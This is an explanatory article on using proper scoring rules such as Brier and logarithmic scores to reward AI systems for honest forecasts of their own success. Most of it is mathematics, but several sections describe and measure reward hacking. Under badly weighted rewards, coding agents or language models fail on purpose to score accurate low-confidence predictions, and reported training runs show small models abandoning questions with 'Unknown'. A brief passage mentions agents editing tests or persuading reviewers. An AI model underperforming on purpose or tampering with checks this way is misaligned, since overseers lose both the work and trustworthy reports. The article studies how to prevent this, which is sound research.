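# Scoring an AI's predictions of its own success: when the reward makes its reports truthful

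## How a proper scoring rule rewards an honest forecast

A proper scoring rule is a formula for rewarding probability forecasts under which a forecaster expects the highest reward when it states the probability it actually believes. The idea comes from mid-twentieth-century weather forecasting, and statisticians, economists and psychologists have used it heavily since. A new application is to AI systems, which now do a great deal of work that nobody checks line by line. The people who receive that work would like to know how likely it is to be right, and one way to find out is to ask the system that did it and reward its answer with a proper scoring rule. Most of the difficulties arise because an AI system has a good deal of control over whether its own work succeeds, whereas a weather forecaster cannot change the weather.

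Suppose a software company gives a bug to a coding agent, a program built around a large language model that reads source code, edits files and runs commands. The agent writes a fix and reports a probability, c, that it will work. Any such report by an AI system about its own work is a self-assessment. The company then runs its tests and records the outcome as 1 if the fix passes and 0 if it fails. The agent's success probability, p, is the chance of success given what the agent knows, and the report is honest when c = p. The company is the principal, the party that asks for the report, sets the reward and acts on the report.

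Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a system with a reward. The system attempts many tasks, a program computes a numerical reward for each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters to make whatever earned more reward more likely. A rollout is one attempt from start to finish. Here, it starts with the bug report, includes the fix and the stated probability, and ends with the test result, after which the program can compute the reward.

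### Calibration and discrimination

A single report can almost never be shown to be wrong. If the agent states a 0.7 chance that its fix will work and the fix fails, the report may still be right, because such fixes should fail three times in ten. Over many reports, two qualities can be measured.

An agent's reports are calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the fixes it rates at 70% work. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, calls a predictor calibrated if its predictions are "conditionally correct". Discrimination is how well the reports separate successes from failures, regardless of how high or low the reports are overall. A common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher report than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half.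 An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell its successes from its failures, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose 70 of 100 fixes work. An agent that states 0.7 every time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so its reports don't help anyone choose which fixes to review by hand. An agent that states 0.52 for every working fix and 0.51 for every broken one has an AUROC of 1, but its numbers are far from the actual success rates of 100% and 0%. Real forecasters tend to fall in between. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20% and half of the forecasts of 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wet days from dry ones, but they greatly overestimated the chance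 of rain when they forecast 80% or more.

### The rules

Weather services had graded their forecasters for decades, and a forecaster who understood the grading formula could score well by "hedging" or "playing the system", forecasting whatever scored best instead of what he thought would happen. Glenn Brier wanted a formula that gave forecasters no reason to do this.

Write A(c) for what the agent receives if it reports c and succeeds, and B(c) for what it receives if it reports c and fails. An agent with success probability p that reports c expects

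pA(c) + (1 − p)B(c).

The rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a higher expected reward than c = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward.

Requiring a scoring rule only to be proper, rather than strictly proper, is a weak condition. A constant score meets it because every report, including the honest one, earns the same. A rule that gives a score of 1 when the report is on the correct side of one half and 0 otherwise also meets it. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, such a threshold rule cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold, so an agent with p = 0.7 does equally well by reporting 0.7 or 0.95.

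The two most widely used strictly proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome. Its negative serves as the reward, so A(c) = −(1 − c)² and B(c) = −c². The logarithmic rule gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent assigned to what happened, so A(c) = ln c and B(c) = ln(1 − c). In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out that the logarithmic rule is also the negative of the loss used to train large language models on text, so these models are trained with a proper scoring rule long before anyone asks them about their own work.

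Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that some work treats the score as a reward to maximise and some as a penalty to minimise, with most recent work doing the latter. Brier's original score is twice the figure used here because it adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain.

### Why 0.7 beats 1

Suppose the coding agent's success probability is 0.7. The table gives the agent's expected reward for several reports under three rules. Under the linear rule, the reward is minus the absolute difference between the report and the outcome.

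| Report c | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.693 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | −0.22 | −0.632 | −0.46 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.611 | −0.42 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.639 | −0.38 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.765 | −0.34 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | −0.30 |

Under Brier and under the logarithmic rule the best report is 0.7. Under the linear rule the reward climbs all the way to 1.

If the agent raises its report by a small amount d, the linear rule gives it d more if the fix works and d less if it fails. Since success is more likely than failure, each increase raises the expected score until the report reaches 1. The expected absolute error is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c, which *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) describes as linear in each argument, so it is smallest at one end of the range of possible reports. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on experimental economics,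 concludes that the best report is 0 for any belief below one half and 1 for any belief above it. A company using the linear rule therefore could not tell a fix with a 55% chance of working from one with a 99% chance.

When the error is squared, raising the report slightly from c to c + d increases the reward by about 2(1 − c)d on success and lowers it by about 2cd on failure. If the probability of success is 0.7 and the agent reports c = 0.7, it would gain 0.6d with probability 0.7 and lose 1.4d with probability 0.3. The expected gain and loss are both 0.42d, so the agent has no reason to change its report. For a general probability of success p, the derivative of the expected Brier reward is 2(p − c), which is zero only at c = p.

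This assumes that the forecaster cares only about expected reward. People often care about risk too, and a cautious person may report a probability closer to one half than they believe, to avoid the worst payments. Healy lists the standard fixes, which include paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. The assumption is more plausible for an AI system in training, because standard reinforcement learning pushes the system toward higher average reward, but how close the trained system gets to the optimum is an empirical question.

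### Tangent lines to a convex curve

The Brier and logarithmic scores belong to a large family, and a single picture describes every member. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who later designed the programming language Lisp, published a general characterisation in 1956, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that Gleason had found an error in the 1956 version affecting the case of just two possible weathers, and admitted that he had never understood exactly what was at issue. A fix that works or fails also has just two possible outcomes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the rigorous statement for this case. It is the report version of a paper that became the standard reference after its publication in 2007.

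A report of c receives a score of A(c) if the agent succeeds and B(c) if it fails. As a function of the success probability p, the expected score is a straight line from B(c) at p = 0 to A(c) at p = 1, with slope A(c) − B(c). Each possible report has its own line, and the agent will choose the report whose line is highest at its own p.

Now trace the highest line at each p. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines always curves upward or stays straight, which is to say that it is convex. If the scheme is honest, the highest line at p is the one marked p, so the height of this edge is what an honest agent expects to earn:

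V(p) = pA(p) + (1 − p)B(p).

This is the truthful value. The line marked p touches V at p and lies on or below it everywhere else, which makes it a tangent. A tangent has the same slope as the curve at the point of contact, and so

V′(p) = A(p) − B(p).

The construction also runs backwards. Draw any convex curve V, and the payments

A(c) = V(c) + (1 − c)V′(c) and B(c) = V(c) − cV′(c)

form a proper scoring rule. If the curve is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at a single point and the rule is strictly proper. Where the curve has a kink, any line that passes through the kink without rising above the curve will serve. Gneiting and Raftery's theorem is that, apart from technical conditions on infinite payments, there are no other proper rules.

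Under the Brier rule, an agent that honestly reports its success probability p has an expected score of V(p) = −p(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and falls to −0.25 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.7, V is −0.21 and its slope is 0.4. A report of 0.7 therefore scores A = −0.21 + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.09 if the agent succeeds and B = −0.21 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.49 if it fails. If the agent reports 0.7 when its success probability is 0.5, its expected score is −0.29, compared with −0.25 for an honest report.

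The picture also shows why the linear rule fails. An agent that reported honestly under that rule would expect to earn −2p(1 − p), which is a convex curve. But the ticket for 0.7 has a slope of 0.4, while the tangent to the curve at 0.7 has a slope of 0.8. The tickets cross the curve instead of touching it from below, so at almost every p some other ticket is higher than the honest one. For honest reporting to earn the most, the curve must be convex and each ticket must be tangent to it.

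The slope V′(p) is also how much more the agent receives for succeeding than for failing once it has reported p. Under the Brier score it equals 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. An agent that has honestly reported 0.3 gets −0.49 if its fix works and −0.09 if it fails, so it scores higher by failing. This becomes a serious problem once the agent can fail on purpose.

Any convex curve will do, so the principal has to choose one, and the choice determines where misreporting is penalized most. Reporting c when the true probability is p lowers the expected score by the vertical gap at p between V and the tangent drawn at c. Under the Brier rule, this gap depends only on the distance between c and p. Reporting 0.59 when p is 0.5 lowers the expected score by 0.0081, and so does reporting 0.99 when p is 0.9. Under the logarithmic rule, the same two errors lower it by about 0.016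 and 0.144, so the penalty for the exaggeration near certainty is almost nine times as large.

Gneiting and Raftery connect proper scoring rules to the decisions that a forecast serves. Suppose a company will install a fix only if its chance of working exceeds some threshold, perhaps 0.6 for an internal tool and 0.99 for a payment system. A proper rule amounts to a weighted mixture of the scores for such yes-or-no decisions. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic rule puts more weight on those near 0 and 1. That is a reason for a company with payment systems to prefer the logarithmic rule. But this rule also gives an infinite penalty for a single failure after a report of 1, which would wreck a training run unless somebody capped it.

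### The two parts of the Brier penalty

With the minus sign dropped, the expected Brier penalty for a report c is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². Multiplied out, this is c² − 2cp + p, and adding and subtracting p² gives

(c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (c − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero for an honest agent. The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report, only on how predictable the outcome is. It is zero when success or failure is certain and largest, at 0.25, when the odds are even. For the agent with p = 0.7 that reports 0.9, the two terms are 0.04 and 0.21, which add up to the 0.25 in the table.

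Under the Brier score, misstating a probability slightly can raise the expected penalty much less than moving to a slightly less predictable case. Hoessly (2025) calculates both effects for medical forecasts in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. Misstating a probability by 0.1 raises the expected penalty by only 0.01, whatever the true probability. Moving from a patient whose risk is 0.1 to one whose risk is 0.2 raises it by 0.07, seven times as much, even when each forecast states the true risk.

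Raw Brier scores are therefore a poor way to compare forecasters who face different tasks. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect forecasts of risks spread evenly between 0 and 1 had a median score of 0.167. Forecasts that overstated the risk by 0.1, in a setting where outcomes were easier to predict, scored 0.064. Comparing two coding agents would be misleading in the same way if one of them got all the easy bugs. As long as someone else assigns the bugs and the agent cannot alter its chances of fixing them, it cannot change p(1 − p), so the term makes scores harder to compare but does not affect the agent's incentives.

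### Honest and correct

Predictability depends on what the forecaster knows. Imagine two agents whose fixes each work 70% of the time. The first cannot tell its good fixes from its bad ones, so its honest report is always 0.7 and its expected penalty is 0.21. The second can see that half its fixes have a 95% chance of working and half have a 45% chance, so its honest reports are 0.95 and 0.45 and its expected penalty is 0.1475. Both agents are honest and perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a lower penalty because it has more information. Brier's paper gives a small real example of ten rain forecasts, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

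A scoring rule can reward an agent for knowing its chance of success, but it cannot give the agent that knowledge. So far, p has stood for both the agent's belief and the chance that its information supports, but the two differ when an agent is badly informed or overconfident. Suppose the agent is 95% confident in a class of fixes that work 60% of the time. It expects the lowest penalty, 0.0475, from reporting 0.95. Its actual penalty will average 0.3625, whereas reports of 0.6 would have averaged 0.24. The report of 0.95 is honest but wrong, and a company that relied on it would install many broken fixes. No strictly proper rule could have drawn a better number from this agent, because under every such rule an agent that believes 0.95 expects to do best by reporting 0.95.

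Training can close the gap in another way. Over many rollouts, parameters that produce reports near 0.6 on such fixes receive more reward than parameters that produce 0.95, so the algorithm shifts the system toward 0.6. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the same two uses in statistics, where a proper scoring rule can elicit an expert's belief or serve as the loss function for fitting a model to data. Fitting relies on the frequencies in the data and doesn't require assuming that the model believes anything. Calling the resulting reports honest does require assuming that it has beliefs, and Oesterheld and colleagues state their assumption that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to the AI model.

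### McCarthy's assumption

Each of these arguments varies c while holding p fixed. McCarthy stated this condition in 1956. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote it as the assumption that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The assumption clearly holds for weather forecasts.

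McCarthy's 1981 letter shows how the incentive problem changes when the person being paid controls the outcome. It first considers a weatherman, whom the client pays to reveal his true probabilities, and then a contractor whose actions alone determine the outcome of a business. McCarthy conjectured that the only way to make such a contractor work as hard as an owner would is to sell him the business. If he cannot afford it and the owner cannot observe his effort, the various forms of contract motivate him only partially. A coding agent that forecasts whether its own fix will work is in both positions, because it reports a probability and also affects the outcome.

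The agent can violate the assumption in several ways. It can put in less work or deliberately break the fix, which lets it forecast failure with confidence. If it forecasts how many bugs it will close this week, it can stop when it reaches that number. Its report may also decide whether it is assigned the bug, and if it gains or loses by having the work, it has a reason to misreport its chance of success. The company may respond to a low report by sending an engineer to help, so the forecast changes the outcome through the company's action. The company also relies on a test suite or a reviewer to judge success, and an agent that can edit the tests or persuade the reviewer can make its forecast come true without working on the bug.

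## When the AI can lower its own chance of success

Suppose the coding agent gets a bug that it has a 30% chance of fixing, and its only reward is the negative of its Brier score. If it does its best and honestly reports 0.3, its expected reward is −0.21. If it instead hands in an empty file and reports 0, the tests will fail and its forecast will be perfectly accurate. It will then receive 0, the highest possible reward, even though the company's bug is still not fixed.

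The truthful value V(p) = −p(1 − p) is 0 at both ends, so an agent that is sure to fail scores as well as one that is sure to succeed, and every agent in between scores worse. Any agent can make sure it fails, though it usually can't guarantee success. Even an agent with a 90% chance of success expects −0.09, so it would gain by failing on purpose and predicting that failure, which scores 0. The logarithmic rule has the same problem, because p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is also 0 at both ends.

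Some agents can't fail outright without somebody noticing, and can only do the work slightly better or worse. Because V slopes down below a 50% chance of success and up above it, such an agent gains from each small reduction in its chance when that chance is below 50%, and from each small improvement when it is above.

### Success must pay at least as much as failure

An agent whose best effort succeeds with probability p can lower that chance to any q below p. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one way to do this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The agent does its best with probability q/p and otherwise writes gibberish. It then succeeds with probability q, and if it reports q, its expected reward is V(q). So the agent has no reason to fail on purpose if V never falls as p rises. If V falls over some range of p, an agent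 in that range can increase its expected reward by lowering its chance of success.

Since the slope of V under an honest scheme is A(p) − B(p), the requirement is

A(c) ≥ B(c) at every report c.

The inequality only needs to be checked at the lowest possible report. V is convex, so its slope never decreases as the report rises, and an inequality that holds at the lowest report holds at all the others. The Brier score on its own fails this check, because an agent that reports 0 receives −1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

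### Adding a reward for success

The obvious repair is to pay the agent for succeeding as well as for forecasting. A fixed payment for success doesn't disturb the incentive to report honestly, because it adds the same amount to the expected reward whatever the agent reports. With a payment of 1 on top of the Brier score, A(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and B(c) = −c², and the truthful value becomes

V(p) = p − p(1 − p) = p².

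This rises all the way from 0 to 1. The agent with the difficult bug now expects 0.09 from an honest attempt and 0 from an empty file.

The size of the reward for success matters, though. A company that cared more about accurate reports might double the weight on the Brier score and leave the reward for success at 1. An honest agent's expected reward would then be p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p, which is negative for every p between 0 and 0.5. With the logarithmic score at a weight of 1 instead, it would be p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative up to about 0.65. The table gives an honest agent's expected reward under each scheme.

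| Success probability p | Brier alone | Success + Brier | Success + 2 × Brier | Success + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | −0.23 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The doubled Brier score can reward an agent more for submitting nothing than for submitting a fix, even if the fix works. An agent that honestly reports a 0.2 chance of success receives −0.28 if its fix works and −0.08 if it doesn't. If it had reported 0 and submitted nothing, it would have received 0.

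### Quitting outright and easing off

In the last two columns of the table, V first falls and then rises, so each of these schemes has two thresholds. V starts to rise at the lower threshold, where its slope is zero. This is at p = 0.25 for the doubled Brier score (4p − 1 = 0) and at p = 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, for the logarithmic score. V gets back up to its value at p = 0 at the higher threshold, which is 0.5 for the doubled Brier score and about 0.648 for the logarithmic score.

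The higher threshold applies to an agent that can quit outright. Between 0 and p, a convex curve is highest at one of the two ends, so the agent gains nothing by aiming for a chance of success in between. It compares V(p) with V(0) and either tries its hardest or makes sure it fails. Under the doubled Brier score, it quits whenever its best chance of success is below one half.

The lower threshold applies to an agent that can make only small adjustments. Under the doubled Brier score, an agent with a 0.4 chance of fixing a bug expects a reward of −0.08. A little more testing might raise its chance to 0.45 and its expected reward to −0.045, so it has a reason to improve, and by repeating this it may climb past 0.5. An agent that can quit would have given up on the same bug immediately. Below 0.25, slightly lowering the chance of success raises the expected reward, so the agent drifts toward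 certain failure.

A language model in training is much more like the agent that can quit. It can write "Unknown" and a confidence of 0 in a few words, and if it does so even occasionally, the training algorithm can compare that attempt with the others. Tan and colleagues' algorithm samples eight attempts at each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. On a question where the model succeeds 20% of the time, honest attempts average −0.12 under the doubled Brier score, while an "Unknown" earns 0. Training therefore makes "Unknown" more common, without the model having to plan to fail.

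If the Brier score has weight k, the expected reward for a truthful report is V = p − kp(1 − p). Quitting is never worthwhile when k is 1 or less. When k is above 1, quitting gives a higher expected reward than trying if p is below (k − 1)/k, and V falls until p reaches half that threshold, then rises. With a weight of 1.1, for example, quitting is worthwhile when the chance of success is below 9%.

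In theory, giving a strictly proper scoring rule a small weight in the reward is enough to make honest reporting optimal. A reward for success alone is a proper scoring rule in the weak sense, since no report does better than any other. As *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (2023) points out, adding even an infinitesimal amount of a strictly proper rule to any proper rule gives a strictly proper rule. But with a weight of k, misreporting lowers the expected reward by only k(c − p)², and a training algorithm that has to find the honest report from noisy rewards may need a larger weight.

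### Which schemes are safe

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models with success plus Brier, which made the models' reports much better calibrated with little or no loss of accuracy. They also proved a theorem about a model that chooses its answer to a question, where each possible answer y has some probability p_y of being correct. Whatever answer the model gives, its expected reward is highest if it reports p_y, and if it reports honestly, its expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. This is because an answer y with a report of c earns 2p_y c − c² on average, which is greatest at c = p_y, where it equals p_y².

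Damani and colleagues argue that a model with limited information or computing power may be uncertain whether its answer to a maths problem is right. The model's reported probability concerns that uncertainty, so it can lie between 0 and 1 even though the answer is either right or wrong.

The theorem also extends to other proper scoring rules that are bounded, meaning that the penalty after a success never exceeds the penalty after a failure by more than some fixed amount λ. A reward of λ for success then offsets anything the agent could gain by failing. For the Brier score, the difference between the penalties is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which is at most 1, so a reward of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as the report approaches 0, so no fixed reward is enough for every report. At a report of one in a million, the difference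 is nearly 14.

Tan and colleagues went further and characterised all the safe schemes, which they call "non-hackable". The result is easiest to see in terms of the curve V. Honest reporting forces the two payments to move together:

A′(c) = (1 − c)V″(c) and B′(c) = −cV″(c).

Here V″ is the curvature of V, or how sharply V bends at each point. The designer can choose any curvature that is never negative and has a finite integral starting from 0, and then any two payments at a report of 0 with A(0) ≥ B(0). Every scheme built this way makes honest reporting optimal and never rewards deliberate failure, and apart from conditions on smoothness, no other scheme does both. If the curvature is positive everywhere, an honest report beats every other report and a higher chance of success always earns more.

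The Brier score has a constant curvature of 2. The logarithmic score has a curvature of 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows so fast near zero that its integral is infinite. This also explains why, however large the added reward for success, there are some reports at which the AI gets a higher total reward by failing.

Tan and colleagues present their result as a generalisation because the extra reward for success may depend on the report, whereas in Damani and colleagues' scheme it is constant. The gain in generality is smaller than it sounds, because if honesty is best under a scheme, it is still best after a fixed reward for success is subtracted. Each of the new schemes could therefore also be written as a fixed reward for success plus a proper scoring rule. The new part is the converse, that a scheme which fails the test at the bottom of the scale will reward some agent for failing.

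Reports near the top of the scale don't give the agent a reason to lower its own chance of success. One scheme that Tan and colleagues tested gives a reward of c for success and c + ln(1 − c) for failure. Failing after a report close to 1 brings an enormous penalty, as under the logarithmic rule, but the reward for success is always higher than the reward for failure, so the agent never gains by quitting. It can always avoid the penalty by reporting less confidence.

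All of this assumes that the agent loses no reward by trying. Under success plus Brier the slope of V is 2p, so improving a very low chance of success adds little to the expected reward. Raising the chance from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925. If training also penalizes long attempts, as it might to save computing time, the penalty could easily exceed 0.0075, and the agent would again get more reward by giving up on the hardest bugs. A larger reward for success helps. Raising it from 1 to 2 makes the slope 1 + 2p, which is never below 1.

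### Quiz penalties and the Brier score

The same reward also follows from a proposal about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence. In the *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Adam Kalai and colleagues (2026) argued that tests which count only correct answers encourage guessing. Under the alternative scoring that Tan and colleagues take from that paper, a correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75, and 9 points at t = 0.9.

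A model with success probability p that answers expects

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. So it should answer if it is more than t confident and otherwise decline.

Now suppose the model doesn't know the threshold. It gives its answer and reports a number c, and the scoring program then counts the answer on every quiz with a threshold below c and treats the model as having declined on the rest. Give the quiz with threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t). These weights add up to 1 between 0 and 1, so the result is a genuine average, with somewhat more weight on lenient quizzes than on strict ones. A correct answer earns

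∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²,

and a wrong answer earns

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

These are exactly the rewards for success plus Brier. The weighting is consistent with the Brier score treating all decision thresholds equally, because the two statements use different units. If a correct answer earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t points, every threshold t has the same weight of 2.

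This derivation also makes it clearer why the model gains nothing by failing on purpose. On each quiz, it scores 0 if it declines, and if it answers, its expected score rises with p, its chance of being right. With the better choice on each quiz, its average expected score can't fall as p rises. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe scheme is a weighted average of such scores, plus a fixed reward for success and a fixed reward for failure, where the success reward is at least as large as the failure reward. The averaging step comes from earlier work by Jiayun Wu and colleagues and by Sean Wu and colleagues. Weighting every quiz equally, in the original units, produces the scheme that gives a reward of c for success and c + ln(1 − c) for failure.

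A company may want its agent to decline hopeless bugs. Tan and colleagues suggest taking a safe scheme and subtracting from each payment what it pays at some chosen report s. The truthful value then falls until p reaches s and rises afterwards. For success plus Brier, it becomes (p − s)². Their description of s as the confidence below which it is better to abstain than to try holds only for an agent that makes small adjustments. An agent that quits and reports 0 receives s², and an honest attempt beats that only if p is above 2s. If a company set s to 0.25, its agent would abandon every bug it had less than an even chance of fixing, exactly as under the doubled Brier score, which is the same scheme on a different scale. The quiz avoids this problem by treating "declined" as a separate outcome with its own payment. The company can then also tell a bug the agent declined from one it tried and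 failed to fix.

### What happened in training

According to Tan and colleagues, Damani and colleagues had tried some unsafe rewards but found no concrete evidence of deliberate failure on practical datasets when they trained for accuracy and calibration together. Tan and colleagues did find such evidence in experiments with three small language models: Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 billion, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. Each model wrote out its reasoning, an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 for its confidence. The program converted the number to a report between 1/202 and 201/202, so no report was exactly 0 or 1. Restricting confidence to whole numbers does little harm because, under a proper rule, the best available report is one of the two values on either side of p.

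Two of the datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, consist of maths problems. In a third, HotpotQA, the model answers a question using ten short texts, two of which are relevant. The most informative dataset was HotpotQA-Modified, a variant adapted from Damani and colleagues, in which the researchers delete two texts from every question. Easy questions keep both relevant texts, medium questions keep one, and hard questions keep neither, so for those the model has to rely on what it remembers from its original training.

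The table shows the share of Qwen 2.5's answers that were correct after training with different rewards. Qwen 2.5 is the only model that was trained on all the datasets.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 67.4% | 42.4% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
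| Success + Brier | 66.8% | 40.6% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Success + 2 × Brier | 67.1% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Success + log | 63.4% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Success + 0.19 × log | 66.6% | 43.3% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

When a scoring rule was the only reward, the model almost entirely stopped answering questions correctly. Its reports were very well calibrated. On BigMath, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about half a percentage point, because the model was nearly always wrong and reported very low confidence.

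On HotpotQA-Modified, the unsafe combined rewards led the model to give up selectively. With the doubled Brier score, it lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions, just under half on medium ones and just over half on hard ones. With the logarithmic score, it lost about two thirds, 85% and 90%. Both patterns fit the thresholds. Quitting raises the expected reward when the chance of success is below 0.5 with the doubled Brier score and below 0.65 with the logarithmic score, so the model should quit more often on harder questions and more often with the logarithmic score. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

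Selective quitting is arguably more worrying than total collapse because it is easier to miss. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy might rise during training while the model abandons some questions. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would then miss the problem.

On DeepMath both unsafe combinations eliminated correct answers, while on BigMath the doubled Brier score had almost no effect. The thresholds explain part of this difference. The model trained on success alone solves 67% of BigMath problems but only 42% of DeepMath problems, which puts many more DeepMath problems in the range where quitting earns more reward than trying. But it solves only 32% of the hardest third of BigMath, and the doubled Brier score left that figure unchanged too. That 32% may average some problems the model nearly always solves with many it never solves, and giving up on the latter loses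 no correct answers. How quickly the model improves before it discovers quitting may also matter. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when the behaviour appears.

The last row of the table shows that a logarithmic score can be made safe with a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. At the lowest report the program allowed, 1/202, the reward is then exactly 0 for success and about −0.001 for failure, so success is rewarded at least as much as failure at every report the model can make. Cutting off the extreme reports was necessary but would not have been enough. The full-weight logarithmic score had the same cut-off, but at the lowest report it was over 5 points higher for failure than for success, before adding the single point for success.

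The smaller weight made the reports less accurate. On the hardest third of BigMath, the model trained with it solved 31% of the problems and stated an average confidence of about 62%. The model trained with success plus Brier also solved 31%, but its average confidence was about 50%.

A safe reward didn't always preserve accuracy either. The scheme that gives c for success and c + ln(1 − c) for failure passes every theoretical test, and it did no harm on BigMath, but on DeepMath accuracy fell to 26%. The theory compares honest agents with one another, and a model at the start of training is far from honest. Before reinforcement learning on DeepMath, the model solved about 16% of the problems but stated an average confidence of about 93%. Even under success plus Brier, it averaged −0.56, so quitting with a report of 0, which scores 0, would be a big improvement. Honest attempts with a 16%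 chance of success would do only slightly better than quitting, scoring about 0.03 under success plus Brier and 0.01 under the other scheme. A noisy training process could easily settle on quitting when the advantage of trying is that small, though Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The other two models largely followed the same pattern. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 3 only on DeepMath and HotpotQA-Modified, and Gemma 4 only on HotpotQA-Modified. All three models are very small by current standards. A more capable model would succeed more often, so fewer tasks would fall below the thresholds, but it might also discover the quitting option sooner.

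### Choosing among the safe schemes

Safe schemes differ in how they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. The Brier score penalizes both equally. If the curvature of V increases with the report, overstating loses more reward than understating by the same amount. For example, under the scheme that gives c for success and c + ln(1 − c) for failure, an agent with an even chance of success loses about 0.055 by reporting 0.7 and about 0.032 by reporting 0.3. An agent that is unsure of its own p should therefore lean toward the lower report. If the curvature decreases with the report, understating loses more.

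Tan and colleagues ordered eight schemes from those that favour overconfidence to those that favour underconfidence, with success plus Brier near the middle. The first was the plain reward for success, which doesn't depend on the report. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5 trained on that reward overstated its accuracy by 32 percentage points on average. It overstated by 18 points with the second scheme, 4 with the third and 2 with success plus Brier. With one of the schemes designed to favour underconfidence, it understated by 4 points. The results didn't follow the order perfectly, since the model overstated by half a point with the scheme at the far underconfident end. But the trend also appeared on the other datasets and models, apart from Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where many responses were in an invalid format.

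A small average error can hide large ones. With success plus Brier, the model understated its accuracy by 9 points on the easiest third of BigMath and overstated it by 19 points on the hardest third. A company that uses reports to decide which difficult fixes to check by hand would care much more about the 19-point error than about the average. It might choose a curvature that reduces overconfidence on hard bugs, even if that causes some underconfidence on easy ones.

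### Forecasters who can sabotage a project

Economists and computer scientists encountered this problem in human forecasters before anyone trained a language model on its own forecasts. Some companies run internal prediction markets, where employees trade contracts that pay out if, for example, a product ships on time. The contract's price serves as a forecast, but an employee who has bet against an on-time launch can profit by delaying it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give this example and that of a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen. They call a forecasting scheme "principal-aligned" if it gives nobody a reason to take actions that harm the principal, and they characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property. When there are only two outcomes and the principal prefers success, the property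 is equivalent to the condition for the coding agent, that a forecaster must never receive more for failure than for success.

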